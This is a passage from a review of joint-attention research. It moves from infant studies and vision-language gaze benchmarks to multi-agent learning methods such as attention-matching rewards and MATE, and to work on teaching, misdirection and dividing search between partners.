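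Nagai's self-taught robot can turn to the object the caregiver is looking at, but it can't draw the caregiver's attention to anything or check whether the caregiver has noticed where the robot is looking. In a Stag Hunt, such a robot could find out that its partner had seen the stag, but the partner would have no assurance that the robot had seen it too.

The first skill may help a lot with learning words, although the 18-month-olds mentioned earlier who followed a robot's gaze didn't learn the names it gave objects.

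Kaplan and Hafner define joint attention more strictly than most. They require both partners to have the goal of attending to the same *aspect* of an object. Two robots that look at a toy rabbit, each able to tell that the other is looking, don't meet this definition if one wants to play with the rabbit and the other is drawn to its colour. Many psychologists would call this joint attention, and a mother can surely teach her child the word "duck" while the child is mainly interested in the colour yellow. Kaplan and Hafner acknowledge that their view is controversial.

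### How well vision models read gaze

Software agents in a simulation can read each other's attention maps directly, but a machine that works with people has to judge from images where those people are looking. Two recent benchmarks test whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can do this.

*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents 489,000 questions based on about 124,000 photographs. A question might describe a man in a photograph and ask what he is looking at, which of eight directions he is looking in, or the exact point he is looking at. Some descriptions fit nobody in the photograph or more than one person, and the model should point out the problem. The table shows results for about 1,000 test questions. Distances treat the picture's width and height as 1 each, so 0.1 is a tenth of the way across.

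| Model | Correct direction | Average distance from the right point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 0.217 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48.8% | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning | 85.2% | 0.063 |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on direction from 33.4% to 85.6% on the full test set. The commercial models therefore did badly on a task that a much smaller model could learn from examples. Some of their mistakes may have come from picking the wrong person, since the questions identified people only by description.

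Wang, Cui and colleagues also asked models to describe what the person was looking at. A larger Qwen model wrote the reference answers and judged the descriptions, which may have favoured the fine-tuned Qwen model. The results for direction and distance are more trustworthy because they depend on where human annotators marked the target. The benchmark doesn't give a human score for comparison.

In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) mark the person's head with a box, so the model doesn't have to work out who the question is about. They also ask about pairs of people, including whether the two are looking at each other or sharing attention. They score these answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the real cases and raises fewer false alarms. Half of the pairs were real cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67.

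| Model | Average distance from the right point | Average error in direction | Shared attention (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist gaze model | 0.096 | 11.0° | 0.817 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 16.4° | 0.726 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 22.4° | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.211 | 29.9° | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning | 0.107 | 14.2° | 0.723 |

On the full set of photographs, the specialist model was about as accurate as a single human, with an average distance error of 0.094 compared with 0.096 for the human. On video frames, the model's error was nearly twice the human's (0.097 compared with 0.051).

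The general models' scores for shared attention are unimpressive, since 0.726 is only slightly better than always answering "yes" would score. They did better at recognising when two people were looking at each other, where ChatGPT scored 0.879 and Gemini 0.850. Models newer than those in the table may well do better on all of these tasks.

Fine-tuning Qwen on several datasets and both kinds of task raised its score for shared attention from 0.520 to 0.803 on a collection of videos of children with adults. The specialist model scored 0.732. But these tests use single frames, so they measure something closer to gaze overlap than to coordinated joint attention.

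Giving the untuned Qwen model worked examples with step-by-step reasoning cut its average distance from the gaze target from 0.332 to 0.215, but lowered its score for shared attention from 0.630 to 0.538. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues suggest that models judge social situations more from general knowledge of such scenes than from careful geometry. If so, a model might recognise a typical scene of a mother and child sharing a toy without working out where either is looking, and could wrongly report shared attention when the child looks elsewhere.

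### Coding caregiver-infant play automatically

Gaze models could also help psychologists, who often have to code video by hand. *Automated Detection of Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention in Dual-Camera Settings* (Kosmydel, Gajewski and Białek, 2026) describes a detector trained on recordings of 13 caregivers and infants playing in a laboratory, with one camera facing each partner. The detector takes features from an existing gaze model and combines the two views to decide whether the partners are looking at each other or at the same target.

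Kosmydel and colleagues tested the detector on two recordings they had left out of training, and balanced the frames so that guessing would be right about half of the time. The detector was right 80.8% of the time for mutual gaze and 77.6% for joint attention. Llama 4, a general vision-language model, was right 60.5% and 59.5% of the time, and was far slower. The test recordings may have come from families whose other sessions were used in training, so the detector could do worse with new families. The researchers don't report how often human coders agreed, so it is hard to know how much better a detector could do.

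The balanced test also makes the detector look more useful than it would be on ordinary recordings, where joint attention is less common. It found 74.5% of the frames with joint attention and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others. If joint attention filled 10% of a 1,000-frame session, the detector would correctly flag about 75 frames and wrongly flag about 173, so only 30% of its detections would be right.

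## Artificial agents trained to share attention

In a simulation, a program can compare two agents' attention maps directly, without estimating gaze from images. Lee and colleagues used this comparison to reward agents for attending to the same things at the same time. As far as they knew, nobody had previously used joint attention to help artificial agents coordinate with each other.

### Rewarding agents for matching their maps

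Lee and colleagues' agents move around small grid worlds and can see the whole grid. Every step of training works like this:

1. Each agent's network produces four sets of weights over the squares of the grid, and the program averages them into a single map.
2. The program measures how much each agent's map differs from every other agent's.
3. It adds up the differences, multiplies the total by a small constant and subtracts the result from every agent's reward.

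The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If A and B are two agents' maps and M is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ A ln(A/M) + ½ Σ B ln(B/M),

where each sum runs over all the squares. Suppose the grid has only two squares, with a stag on one and berries on the other. One agent's map is (0.9, 0.1), so it attends mostly to the stag, and the other's is (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each of the two sums comes to

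0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The divergence is therefore about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to about 0.69 for maps with no overlap.

Each agent learns to maximise r + β·r(JA), where r is its task reward and r(JA), the bonus for joint attention, is minus the total divergence. The bonus is therefore a penalty that shrinks as the agents' attention maps become more alike. Lee and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 over the first 200,000 steps, because the maps are likely to be noisy early in training. Their total counts each pair of agents twice, so when β is 0.01 the two agents above would each lose about 0.007 points per step. This is small compared with the rewards in their version of the Stag Hunt, where berries are worth 1 point and a stag is worth 5 to each agent, so an agent can still attend to something else when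 the task requires it.

Two agents that attend to the same patch of wall have a divergence of 0, so they earn the full bonus. Only the task reward gives them a reason to choose something more useful. The agents never see each other's attention maps, which the program uses only to calculate rewards during training. An agent has to work out what its partner is attending to by watching how the partner moves.

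### What the bonus added

Lee and colleagues compared their agents with the same agents without the bonus, simpler agents with no attention map, and agents trained with MADDPG, an established method in which a central program evaluates all the agents' actions together during training. Much of the improvement came from the attention architecture, since even without the bonus, agents with attention maps learned the coordination tasks better than the simpler agents and the MADDPG agents. The table shows what the bonus added.

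| Task | What the agents have to do | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Meetup | Gather at the same landmark | Better coordination |
| ColorGather | Collect coins of the same colour | None |
| StagHunt | Catch stags together or pick berries alone | Agents learned to catch stags |
| StagHunt, tested without stags | Pick berries | Lower score |
| StagHunt, tested without berries | Catch stags | Much higher score |
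| TaskList, beside an expert | Complete six steps in order | Faster learning |

In StagHunt, one agent has to stand next to the stag while the other catches it, which seldom happens when agents explore at random. Suppose each agent independently wanders up to the stag on 5% of steps. Both would then be there on only 0.25% of steps. If they always went together, both would be there on 5% of steps, twenty times as often. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents attending to the same thing are more likely to try actions involving it at the same moment. The bonus helps agents discover during training that they can catch a stag, whereas in the experiments with children, a look helped them decide whether to rely on a partner.

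The bonus made no difference in ColorGather because agents lost nothing by picking up a coin of the wrong colour. They could do well by concentrating on the nearest coins, and agents with and without the bonus did this about a quarter of the time. Agents with the bonus scored lower in the test without stags because agents without it had learned to ignore stags and pick berries, which is all that this test requires.

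Each method was trained five times, and the tests with stags or berries removed used only the best run of each method. The results are good evidence that the bonus can help agents find a joint strategy they would otherwise miss, but weaker evidence about how often it does.

TaskList tests whether agents learn faster beside an expert. Each agent has to unlock a door with a key, fetch a ball, open a box, put the ball down and go to a goal, in that order, and none of this requires a partner. Lee and colleagues put two novices in a world with one agent that had already mastered the task. Even without the bonus, these novices learned faster than novices with no expert present, and the bonus sped them up further.

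Of these experiments, this one most resembles a child learning from a caregiver. But the novices' reward depended directly on how well their attention matched the expert's, which gave them an advantage over a child, who has to work out what the caregiver is attending to. The novices might also have benefited from any hint that the key and the door mattered, even one that didn't come from another agent's attention.

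### Coordinating with a stranger

Lee and colleagues tested coordination only between agents that had trained together. Benintendi and colleagues point out that such agents may learn to attend to an arbitrary place as a private signal. For example, two agents might both attend to a corner of the grid before starting a hunt, and a partner from another training run wouldn't know what this meant.

Their own method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), has three parts:

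1. In training, each agent sees its own randomly shuffled version of the scene. If one agent's green card is the other's purple card, always taking the green one no longer produces a reliable match, so the agents don't learn that habit. This technique is called other-play.
2. At every step, each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step. The program first translates the map into the receiving agent's shuffled version of the scene.
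3. A training penalty, or loss, pushes each agent's attention towards the relevant objects that its partner is attending to now or will attend to soon. An object detector tells the program which parts of the scene these objects occupy.

In the third part, the object the partner is attending to has a weight of 1, and an object it will next attend to n steps from now has a weight of ηⁿ. Benintendi and colleagues set η to 0.9 for their card game. Suppose the partner is attending to the red card, will move to the yellow one at the next step and will then stay there. The red card has a weight of 1 and the yellow card a weight of 0.9, so the agent's target is 53% of its attention on red and 47% on yellow.

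If the partner stays on red, the target is 100% red. The agent's penalty is then the negative natural logarithm of the share of its attention on red. The penalty is 1.61 if that share is 20% and 0.11 if it is 90%. The partner faces the same penalty, so both agents can lower their penalties by focusing on the same card.

In the card game, the two agents have seven steps to deliberate, and then each privately picks one of five cards. They score 1 if their cards match and 0 if they don't, so picking at random would score 0.2 on average. The table gives averages over 48 training runs.

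| Training method | With training partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Perfect | Chance |
| Lee and colleagues' bonus | Perfect | Chance |
| Other-play alone | Chance | Chance |
| MATE | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| MATE without shuffled scenes | Perfect | Chance |
| MATE without the partner's map | Chance | Chance |

Benintendi and colleagues tried values of β from 0.0003 to 1 for Lee and colleagues' bonus, and none helped with unfamiliar partners. Other-play removes the private habits without replacing them. MATE agents can agree on a card during the game, and their maps show them gradually converging on it. They do slightly worse with their training partners than agents that have agreed on green, and they still fail with unfamiliar partners about 18% of the time.

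The comparison favours MATE in one respect, because the partner's map is the only information either agent gets about the other, and the rival methods had no such channel. Without one, strangers who see the cards in different orders and colours can't beat chance. But the channel alone isn't enough, because MATE also fell to chance when the researchers kept the channel and removed the penalty tied to objects. They didn't test whether another channel, such as seeing which card the partner points to, would work as well as attention.

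Strangers can sometimes coordinate without a signal. If four cards are grey and one is red, most people would pick the red one and expect a stranger to do the same. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can use focal points to coordinate without communicating, but consistently fail when the obvious choice depends on numerical common sense or subtle cultural knowledge. The card game is designed to have no focal points, so it tests the case where a shared focus should be most useful.

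### Foraging and cooking

Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE on two harder games, with twelve training runs for each method. In a foraging game, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples on a 12-by-12 grid, and they can pick up an apple only by acting together. MATE agents scored 0.460 with their training partners and 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.356 and 0.229 for plain self-play. MATE therefore helped even agents that had trained together. Several apples are equally good targets at any moment, and agents that head for different ones waste time. MATE agents converged on the same apple, while agents trained with other-play alone each attended to their own surroundings.

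The other game was OvercookedV2, in which two agents cook together but only one can see the recipe. The second agent has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner carries. High-entropy training, which appears twice in the table, rewards agents for varying their actions.

| Training method | With training partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 167.6 | 104.2 |
| High-entropy, setting that did best with training partners | 208.6 | 120.6 |
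| High-entropy, setting that did best with strangers | Not given | 125.3 |
| Other-play alone | Not given | 116.8 |
| MATE | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In this game, MATE did best with partners it had not trained with, but plain self-play and high-entropy training did better with training partners.

MATE's lead with unfamiliar partners is also uncertain. It scores 15.4 points higher than other-play, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so chance could easily explain it. Its lead over high-entropy training is even smaller. However, MATE's scores varied much less between pairs, which is useful when the partner isn't known in advance.

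Benintendi and colleagues didn't expect attention to help much here, because each agent receives its partner's map only for squares it can see itself. The two agents' views overlapped on 262 of 400 steps, and on those steps the overlap covered only about 11 of the 50 squares in each view.

A change to the agents' view may have mattered more. Earlier researchers reported that agents trained with other-play scored only 47 with strangers. Benintendi and colleagues got 116.8 after centring each agent's view on itself. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but agents with the older view seem to have formed habits tied to fixed places in the kitchen.

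MATE needs an object detector during training, and the designer has to know in advance what can be shuffled without changing the task. Benintendi and colleagues also tested it only with AI partners. Even the "strangers" had the same network design and training method, and differed only in the random numbers used in training, so they could all produce and read attention maps. A human partner has no map to send, so an agent would have to estimate the person's gaze and cope with errors in that estimate.

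### Keeping track of an expert

An agent can also learn from a partner without matching the partner's attention. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes agents that must visit several goals in the right order in a three-dimensional world. An expert that knows the order is present part of the time. During training, each agent must also predict where the other players are relative to itself. The researchers call the penalty for wrong predictions an attention loss, because it makes the agent keep track of its partner.

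To measure how much an agent learns from the expert, the researchers compare its scores when the expert is present throughout (full), for the first half (half) and not at all (solo). With E as the expert's own score, the measure is

½ (full − solo)/E + ½ (half − solo)/E.

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing does as well as the expert when the expert stays throughout and half as well when the expert leaves halfway, so it scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers the route scores close to 1.

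Agents failed to solve even part of the task when trained without the attention loss, without a memory, or without an expert. The best agent scored 0.85 on new four-goal tasks with human demonstrators, though it had trained only with a computer-controlled expert. This is one of the few methods here that researchers have tested with people.

The attention loss requires less than joint attention, since the agent only has to locate the expert. That is nearly enough in this game because the expert goes to each goal in turn, so its position shows what matters. A parent's hands show an infant at play what matters in much the same way.

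In a simple version of the world, the agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and eventually to find it themselves by trying different orders. The researchers never saw agents start experimenting without first learning from an expert. They also had to keep making the tasks harder so that agents kept relying on the expert.

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied learning without any reward from the task. Their virtual infant explored out of curiosity beside a virtual caregiver whose responses to it resembled play. An attentive caregiver helped the infant learn to predict difficult social and physical events.

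Agents have had more trouble telling whether a partner is addressing them. In an experiment from *The SocialAI School* (2023), an agent has to use the object of the right colour to get an apple, and a partner names a colour as a cue. The partner names one of two colours at random until the agent makes eye contact, and then always names the right one. The agents failed to learn to wait for the cue that followed eye contact. The researchers think the early cues were especially misleading because half of them were correct.

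This experiment comes closer than the others here to the stricter definition of joint attention, because the agent has to infer whether the partner knows they are interacting. But an agent could have passed by learning a simple rule, such as ignoring everything before eye contact. Its failure therefore shows how hard the rule was to learn by trial and error, not that the task required understanding the partner.

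### Agents that predict their own attention

According to attention schema theory, from neuroscience, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to understand other people's. An agent with a similar model might be better at reading a partner's attention, or its own attention might be easier for the partner to read.

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) built agents that predict and adjust their own attention, and tested them in games where a team has to avoid ghosts or clean a maze. These agents did better than agents with other designs, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

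Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the two possible benefits separately. They recorded a sender network's attention while it classified pictures, then scrambled half the recordings. A receiver network had to learn to tell which recordings were genuine, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

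| | Receiver has a model of its own attention | Receiver doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a model of its own attention | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender doesn't | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the sender, so such a model mainly made a network easier to read. Farrell and colleagues found no improvement when they retrained the networks to classify other pictures, which suggests that the model didn't just make them better learners in general.

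But the sender's extra machinery also switched off some of its attention weights completely, and scrambling may be easier to spot in the sparser pattern this left. If so, a designer could get much of the benefit by making attention sparse, without having the network predict it.

Farrell and colleagues then had pairs of networks colour in a picture together without knowing which pixels the partner would choose next. On each turn, both received a reward of

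0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels).

Ten new pixels score 5 with no overlap and about 1.9 with one overlapping pixel. Pairs averaged 2.04 when both networks modelled their own attention, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did.

To do well, the partners had to choose different parts of the picture. Lee and colleagues' bonus would probably hinder this, because it pushes partners towards the same place. Knowing what a partner is attending to can help with either kind of task, but matching the partner's attention helps only when both need the same thing. Benintendi and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn to avoid a partner's focus when they need to divide the work.

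### Training a speaker on a listener's gaze

A system that talks to people can also learn which of its words move a listener's eyes to the right place. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) did this with a vision-language model that describes one object in a picture so that a listener can find it. They first trained a separate model, a simulated listener, on nearly 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to descriptions. It predicts where a person would look after each word.

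Wright and Suhr then trained the speaker by reinforcement learning and tried several ways of rewarding it. One rewards each word for how much closer it brings the listener's gaze to the target, as a fraction of the starting distance. If the gaze starts 100 pixels away and the word "left" brings it to within 40, the reward is 0.6. A simpler method counts the whole description as a success if the gaze lands on the target at any point.

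For comparison, they trained speakers with an ordinary vision model as the listener. The model pointed at the object it predicted the speaker was describing, either after each word or only after the last. Finally, they tested all the speakers with people, who clicked on the object they thought was being described.

| Speaker | Listeners who found the object | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
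| Simulated gaze, reward for reaching the target | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Simulated gaze, reward for getting closer | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Pointing model, reward for reaching the target | 85.0% | 24.4 |
| Pointing model, reward for getting closer | 73.9% | 4.4 |
| Pointing model, reward for the final answer | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Human-written descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 |

The speaker rewarded for getting closer learned to say "man in pink shirt", while the original model also described the man's hair and which way he was looking. People found the object about as often as with the original model, but in 5.1 seconds instead of 8.2. No single speaker achieved both the 80% success rate and the four-word average.

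Gaze seems to explain only part of this. With the reward for getting closer, the pointing model produced a speaker nearly as brief and accurate as the one trained on simulated gaze, so most of the brevity came from judging each word by how much it helped. Gaze made a bigger difference with the reward for reaching the target, where it made descriptions much shorter but somewhat less successful. People's descriptions were more successful than any trained speaker's. Only one trained speaker was briefer than people, averaging 2.0 words, and its listeners found the object just 66.8% of the time.

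### From a shared object to shared words

In all of these experiments, either the agents don't need words or one of them already knows the language. Taniguchi and colleagues ask how two agents could come to share words if neither can observe the other's internal states. Their account uses the free-energy principle, a theory that describes perception as fitting an internal model to sensory input. Free energy measures how badly the model fits, so lower is better.

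The account starts from the fact that two agents looking at the same object should usually perceive related things. Suppose the world contains only ducks and balls, equally often, and each agent recognises what it sees 90% of the time. If both look at the same object, the chance that both perceive a duck is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The chance that both agents perceive a duck is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they look at unrelated objects and 0.41, or 1.64 times as high, if they share an object. The chance that the first agent perceives a duck and the second a ball is 0.09 if they share an object, only 0.36 times as high as if they look at unrelated objects. Taniguchi and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio, about 0.5 for the match and −1.0 for the mismatch, to link the two agents' models. Joint attention thus lets each agent's perception inform the other's before they have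 any words.

If the objects fall into categories, the category of the shared object explains much of this link, which makes it a natural meaning for a word. The agents still have to agree on which word to use for each category. When one agent proposes a word, the other always accepts it if it fits its own view better than its current word does. If the proposed word fits only a fifth as well, the other agent accepts it 20% of the time. They then swap roles. They never exchange images or anything from inside their networks.

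In the simulation with 256 objects described earlier, agents that could reject words also had lower free energy than agents that accepted every proposal or didn't communicate. A second simulation used images of ten scanned fruits and vegetables. Each agent saw them from a different camera angle and first learned to process its own images. Taniguchi and colleagues then stopped training the agents' vision, so any later improvement had to come from learning words and categories.

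Over ten runs, agents that could reject proposals again did better than both comparison groups at sorting the objects and agreeing on names. A central program with access to both agents' internal states got them to agree on names even more often, but made no detectable difference to how well they sorted the objects. These scores all come from views used in training, so they don't show whether the agents could name an apple they hadn't seen before.

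The results show that agents can agree on words when they look at the same object and can reject a bad proposal. How much the shared object contributes is unclear, because the agents looked at the same object in every condition. Taniguchi and colleagues suggest varying how reliably the agents share an object, which would test its contribution.

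## How far findings about children can guide the design of agents

Put as strongly as possible, the argument for borrowing joint attention from children has five steps:

1. Shared focus speeds up children's learning.
2. It does so by a known mechanism.
3. Artificial agents face the problem that this mechanism solves.
4. The engineered version reproduces the mechanism.
5. Agents that have it will therefore cooperate better.

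Lee and colleagues claim much less. They ask only whether a mechanism inspired by human joint attention is useful for training agents. But when a paper starts by discussing infants and ends by reporting a higher score, readers can easily come away believing all five.

Shared focus probably speeds up children's learning somewhat. Toddlers learn an object's name better if they are already attending to the object, although the gains in training trials were mostly small, short-lived or hard to attribute to joint attention. Psychologists still disagree about whether shared focus helps by matching words with what the child sees, keeping the child interested or revealing what the caregiver means. Frank and colleagues' networks learned common nouns without any model of a partner, so some of the benefit may not require social understanding.

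Most of the agents also have a different problem from the child, who has to work out what a word names. The agents have to find the right combination of actions at the same moment. If each agent can take seven actions, there are 49 combinations for two agents and 2,401 for four. Attending to the same thing may well narrow this search, as Lee and colleagues argue, but studies of infants' vocabulary are hardly evidence that it does.

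### What language models learned without it

Large language models are a counterexample to any claim that learning language requires joint attention, because they learn from text without anyone pointing out what the words refer to. The usual reply is that they need far more words than children do. Frank estimates that children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, while developers routinely train even open models on trillions. One trillion words is nearly 29,000 times the midpoint of that range.

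Joint attention could help explain this gap, but the gap isn't evidence that it does. Frank mentions richer interaction with caregivers only as a possible reason why children's word learning speeds up. He doubts that changes in the amount or order of speech cause this speedup, partly because language models don't improve when they are given simpler material first. The models' text also comes from people who learned to talk in the ordinary way, so the models may benefit indirectly from those people's early joint attention with caregivers.

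Researchers have begun to test whether interaction could narrow the gap, many of them through the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. So far the results are discouraging:

- *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track for images and text beat the organisers' baselines.
- Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *BabyLM Turns 3*, announced a new track for models that learn from a teacher, with material adapted to the student. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) likewise proposes interactive storytelling, on the grounds that predicting the next word may be too limited a signal.
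- *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model trained on conversations between children and caregivers. As the full title states, neither the dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough.

The model in that study had only transcripts, with no scene for the speakers to attend to. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against joint attention, though it suggests that designers can't get the benefits of caregiving just by copying the conversation.

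### Attention maps and looks

When a mother turns to look at a duck, anyone in the room can see her do it, and her child can check where she is looking by looking again, although she can also fake the look. By contrast, a neural network's attention map stays inside the network unless a program reads it out.

Lee and colleagues reply that their agents' attention is similar to human attention in some ways, since the agents have to filter out most of the scene and choose what to attend to according to their goals and what has happened so far. Farrell and colleagues argue that the details of the mechanism don't matter, because attention gives some features more influence over behaviour in both brains and networks. Anyone who can predict an agent's attention can therefore better predict what it will do.

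This is a good argument for using attention maps to predict behaviour. A map may even be a better guide to attention than gaze is, because, as Kaplan and Hafner point out, gaze only partly reflects what a person is attending to. A child can, for example, stare at a duck while listening for the front door.

But two of Lee and colleagues' agents with the same map may still process the scene differently, because each map averages four sets of weights. Suppose that in one agent, two sets put all their weight on a stag and the other two put all theirs on some berries, while in another agent, each set splits its weight evenly between the stag and the berries. The averages are identical, so the agents earn the full bonus.

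Agents that receive each other's maps also have information that no child has. MATE used this information to let agents match cards with strangers 82% of the time. This is a good design for a software-only team, whose signals don't have to be ones a child could read. It becomes a problem if the partner is a person, or an agent whose designer hasn't made its map available.

Agents can have matching maps without both being aware that they share a focus. Benintendi and colleagues agree that partners need this awareness, and give it as a reason for sending each agent its partner's map. An agent could use the map to notice whether its partner has responded. The researchers didn't test whether agents also keep track of what the partner knows about them, which the higher levels of shared attention require.

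A Stag Hunt in which the partner sometimes stops receiving the agent's map, and the agent can tell when this happens, could test whether the agent takes account of its partner's knowledge. If it does, it should choose the hare more often when the partner has no map, as children did when they had less reason to think their partner would join them. If it hunts the stag regardless, it is probably just reacting to the map it receives.

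### A broader borrowing from human teaching

Some researchers want to borrow much more from human teaching than shared attention. Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, propose a framework in which a teacher and a student exchange messages while each estimates what the other knows. The framework has six "minds": the true state of the world, the teacher's knowledge, the student's knowledge, each one's estimate of the other, and a common mind for what both know that they both know. The common mind includes shared attention, shared goals and a shared understanding of the situation.

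Yuan and Zhu use an example from Tomasello to explain why attention isn't enough. You and a friend are walking to the library when your friend points at some bicycles outside. If you both know that one belongs to the boyfriend you just broke up with, the gesture may mean "let's not go in". If you both know that somebody recently stole your bicycle, it may mean "there it is". You both look at the same bicycles in each case, so you can only understand the gesture through your common knowledge. Lee and colleagues' bonus has nothing that corresponds to this common knowledge.

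The framework also shows how a helpful teacher could speed up learning. Suppose a student has to work out which of four sets a teacher has in mind: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {4, 5} or {1, 2, 4, 6}. The teacher has chosen {4, 5} and can only send the student numbers from that set. If the teacher picks numbers at random, the student can rule out two of the sets as soon as a 5 arrives, but {4, 5, 6} remains possible. If all the sets were equally likely to start with, the student needs eight numbers to be 95% sure that the set is {4, 5}.

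With a helpful teacher, one number is enough:

1. Only {1, 2, 3} contains a 3, so the teacher would send 3 for that set.
2. A 1 or a 2 must therefore mean {1, 2, 4, 6}.
3. The teacher then doesn't need 6 for that set, so 6 must mean {4, 5, 6}.
4. That leaves 5 to mean {4, 5}.

This depends on the teacher following the same reasoning. If the teacher has just picked a number from the set at random and it happens to be 5, the chance that the set is really {4, 5, 6} is

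(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 40%.

The student would be certain of the answer and wrong two times in five.

Yuan and Zhu explicitly assume that the agents are "cooperative and not deceptive", that their goals come to match through learning, and that in most cases the teacher already knows the right answer. To keep the calculations manageable, they model only one level of what each agent thinks the other knows. The framework helps show what different learning methods leave out, and in simple reference games, agents trained this way learned to read more into a message than its literal meaning. But its assumptions describe a good caregiver, and they won't hold for many of the partners an agent meets.

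### Partners who aren't caregivers

A caregiver usually knows more than the child and wants the child to do well. A child who follows her gaze therefore tends to find something worth seeing, and a child who accepts the name she gives an object is nearly always right. An agent that meets an arbitrary partner can't assume that the partner knows more than it does or wants it to do well.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot wrongly assumes that a person is teaching it. In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and must work out whether walking on the grass is acceptable. Someone who only wants to reach the goal may take the path even if the grass is fine, while someone who wants to teach the robot that the grass is fine will walk on it. A robot that expects a lesson will therefore treat the person's choice of the path as stronger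 evidence against walking on the grass than it is. Preschoolers made the same kind of inference when they stopped exploring a toy after a lesson.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one, provided the person and the robot share a goal. Let H₀ be a person who simply does the task and H₁ one who teaches. R₀ is the robot that responds best to H₀, and R₁ the one that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

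U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher, and the last because R₀ is the best response to someone who isn't teaching. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't teaching. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher but doesn't have one.

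Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people moving around a grid where stepping on tiles of some colours made them lose points. Some were playing only for themselves, while others knew a learner would watch them. A simulated robot had to infer which colours were safe. With people who weren't teaching, a robot that expected teaching did worse than one that didn't, as the proof predicts. It also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan suspect people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person didn't help. They suggest designers might do better to make robots easier to teach.

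The proof doesn't cover partners with different goals, who may use attention to mislead. In *Magic and Misdirection*, viewers of a cups-and-balls routine were more likely to miss how the trick worked when the performer used misdirection. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* reports that when people were told to fake, they looked at the wrong object much as honest people looked at the right one. They gave some signs of hiding the real object, such as blinking less, but a partner would have to know to look for them.

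People may still follow someone's gaze after recognising that it is misleading. *The Effect of Trust on Gaze-Mediated Attentional Orienting* describes an experiment in which 40 adults saw some faces that always looked towards a target and others that always looked away from it. The adults came to trust the misleading faces less, but their attention followed both kinds of face equally. Deliberate choices are easier to adjust. In *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children from an African community that until recently lived by hunting and gathering were more likely to mistrust another child's hints when the two were competing. An agent that follows its partner's attention would need a similar way to judge whether their interests match.

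An agent that is easy for others to read is probably at a disadvantage in competition, according to Farrell and colleagues, and their colouring game suggests how. When only one of the two networks had a model of its own attention, that network ended up choosing few pixels while its partner chose more and more. They think the partner had learned to predict it. This did no harm because the two shared their reward, but if each had earned points for its own pixels, the more readable network would probably have scored lower.

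### When partners should look at different things

Even partners who share a goal should often attend to different things. In *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, Wahn and Schmitz (2022) give the example of parents looking for their child in a busy playground, who may do better to search different areas. Lifeguards and airport security staff can divide their work in the same way.

*Searching with and against each other* reports an experiment in which pairs searched a grid of striped patches while each could see where the other was looking. Cooperating partners rarely looked at the same patches early in the search. They took about half as long as people searching alone and made no more errors. Competitors also saw each other's gaze, but they divided the grid less efficiently. In *Coordinating cognition* (2008), pairs searched faster with shared gaze alone than when they could also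 talk, because talking took time. *HeedVision* (2025) describes a display that colours the parts of a three-dimensional scene each partner has already examined, so both can see what remains.

In these tasks, people use information about a partner's attention to avoid duplicating work, whereas a reward for matching that attention would encourage duplication. Benintendi and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn to avoid what a partner is focusing on, and could also use attention to warn a partner or ask for help.

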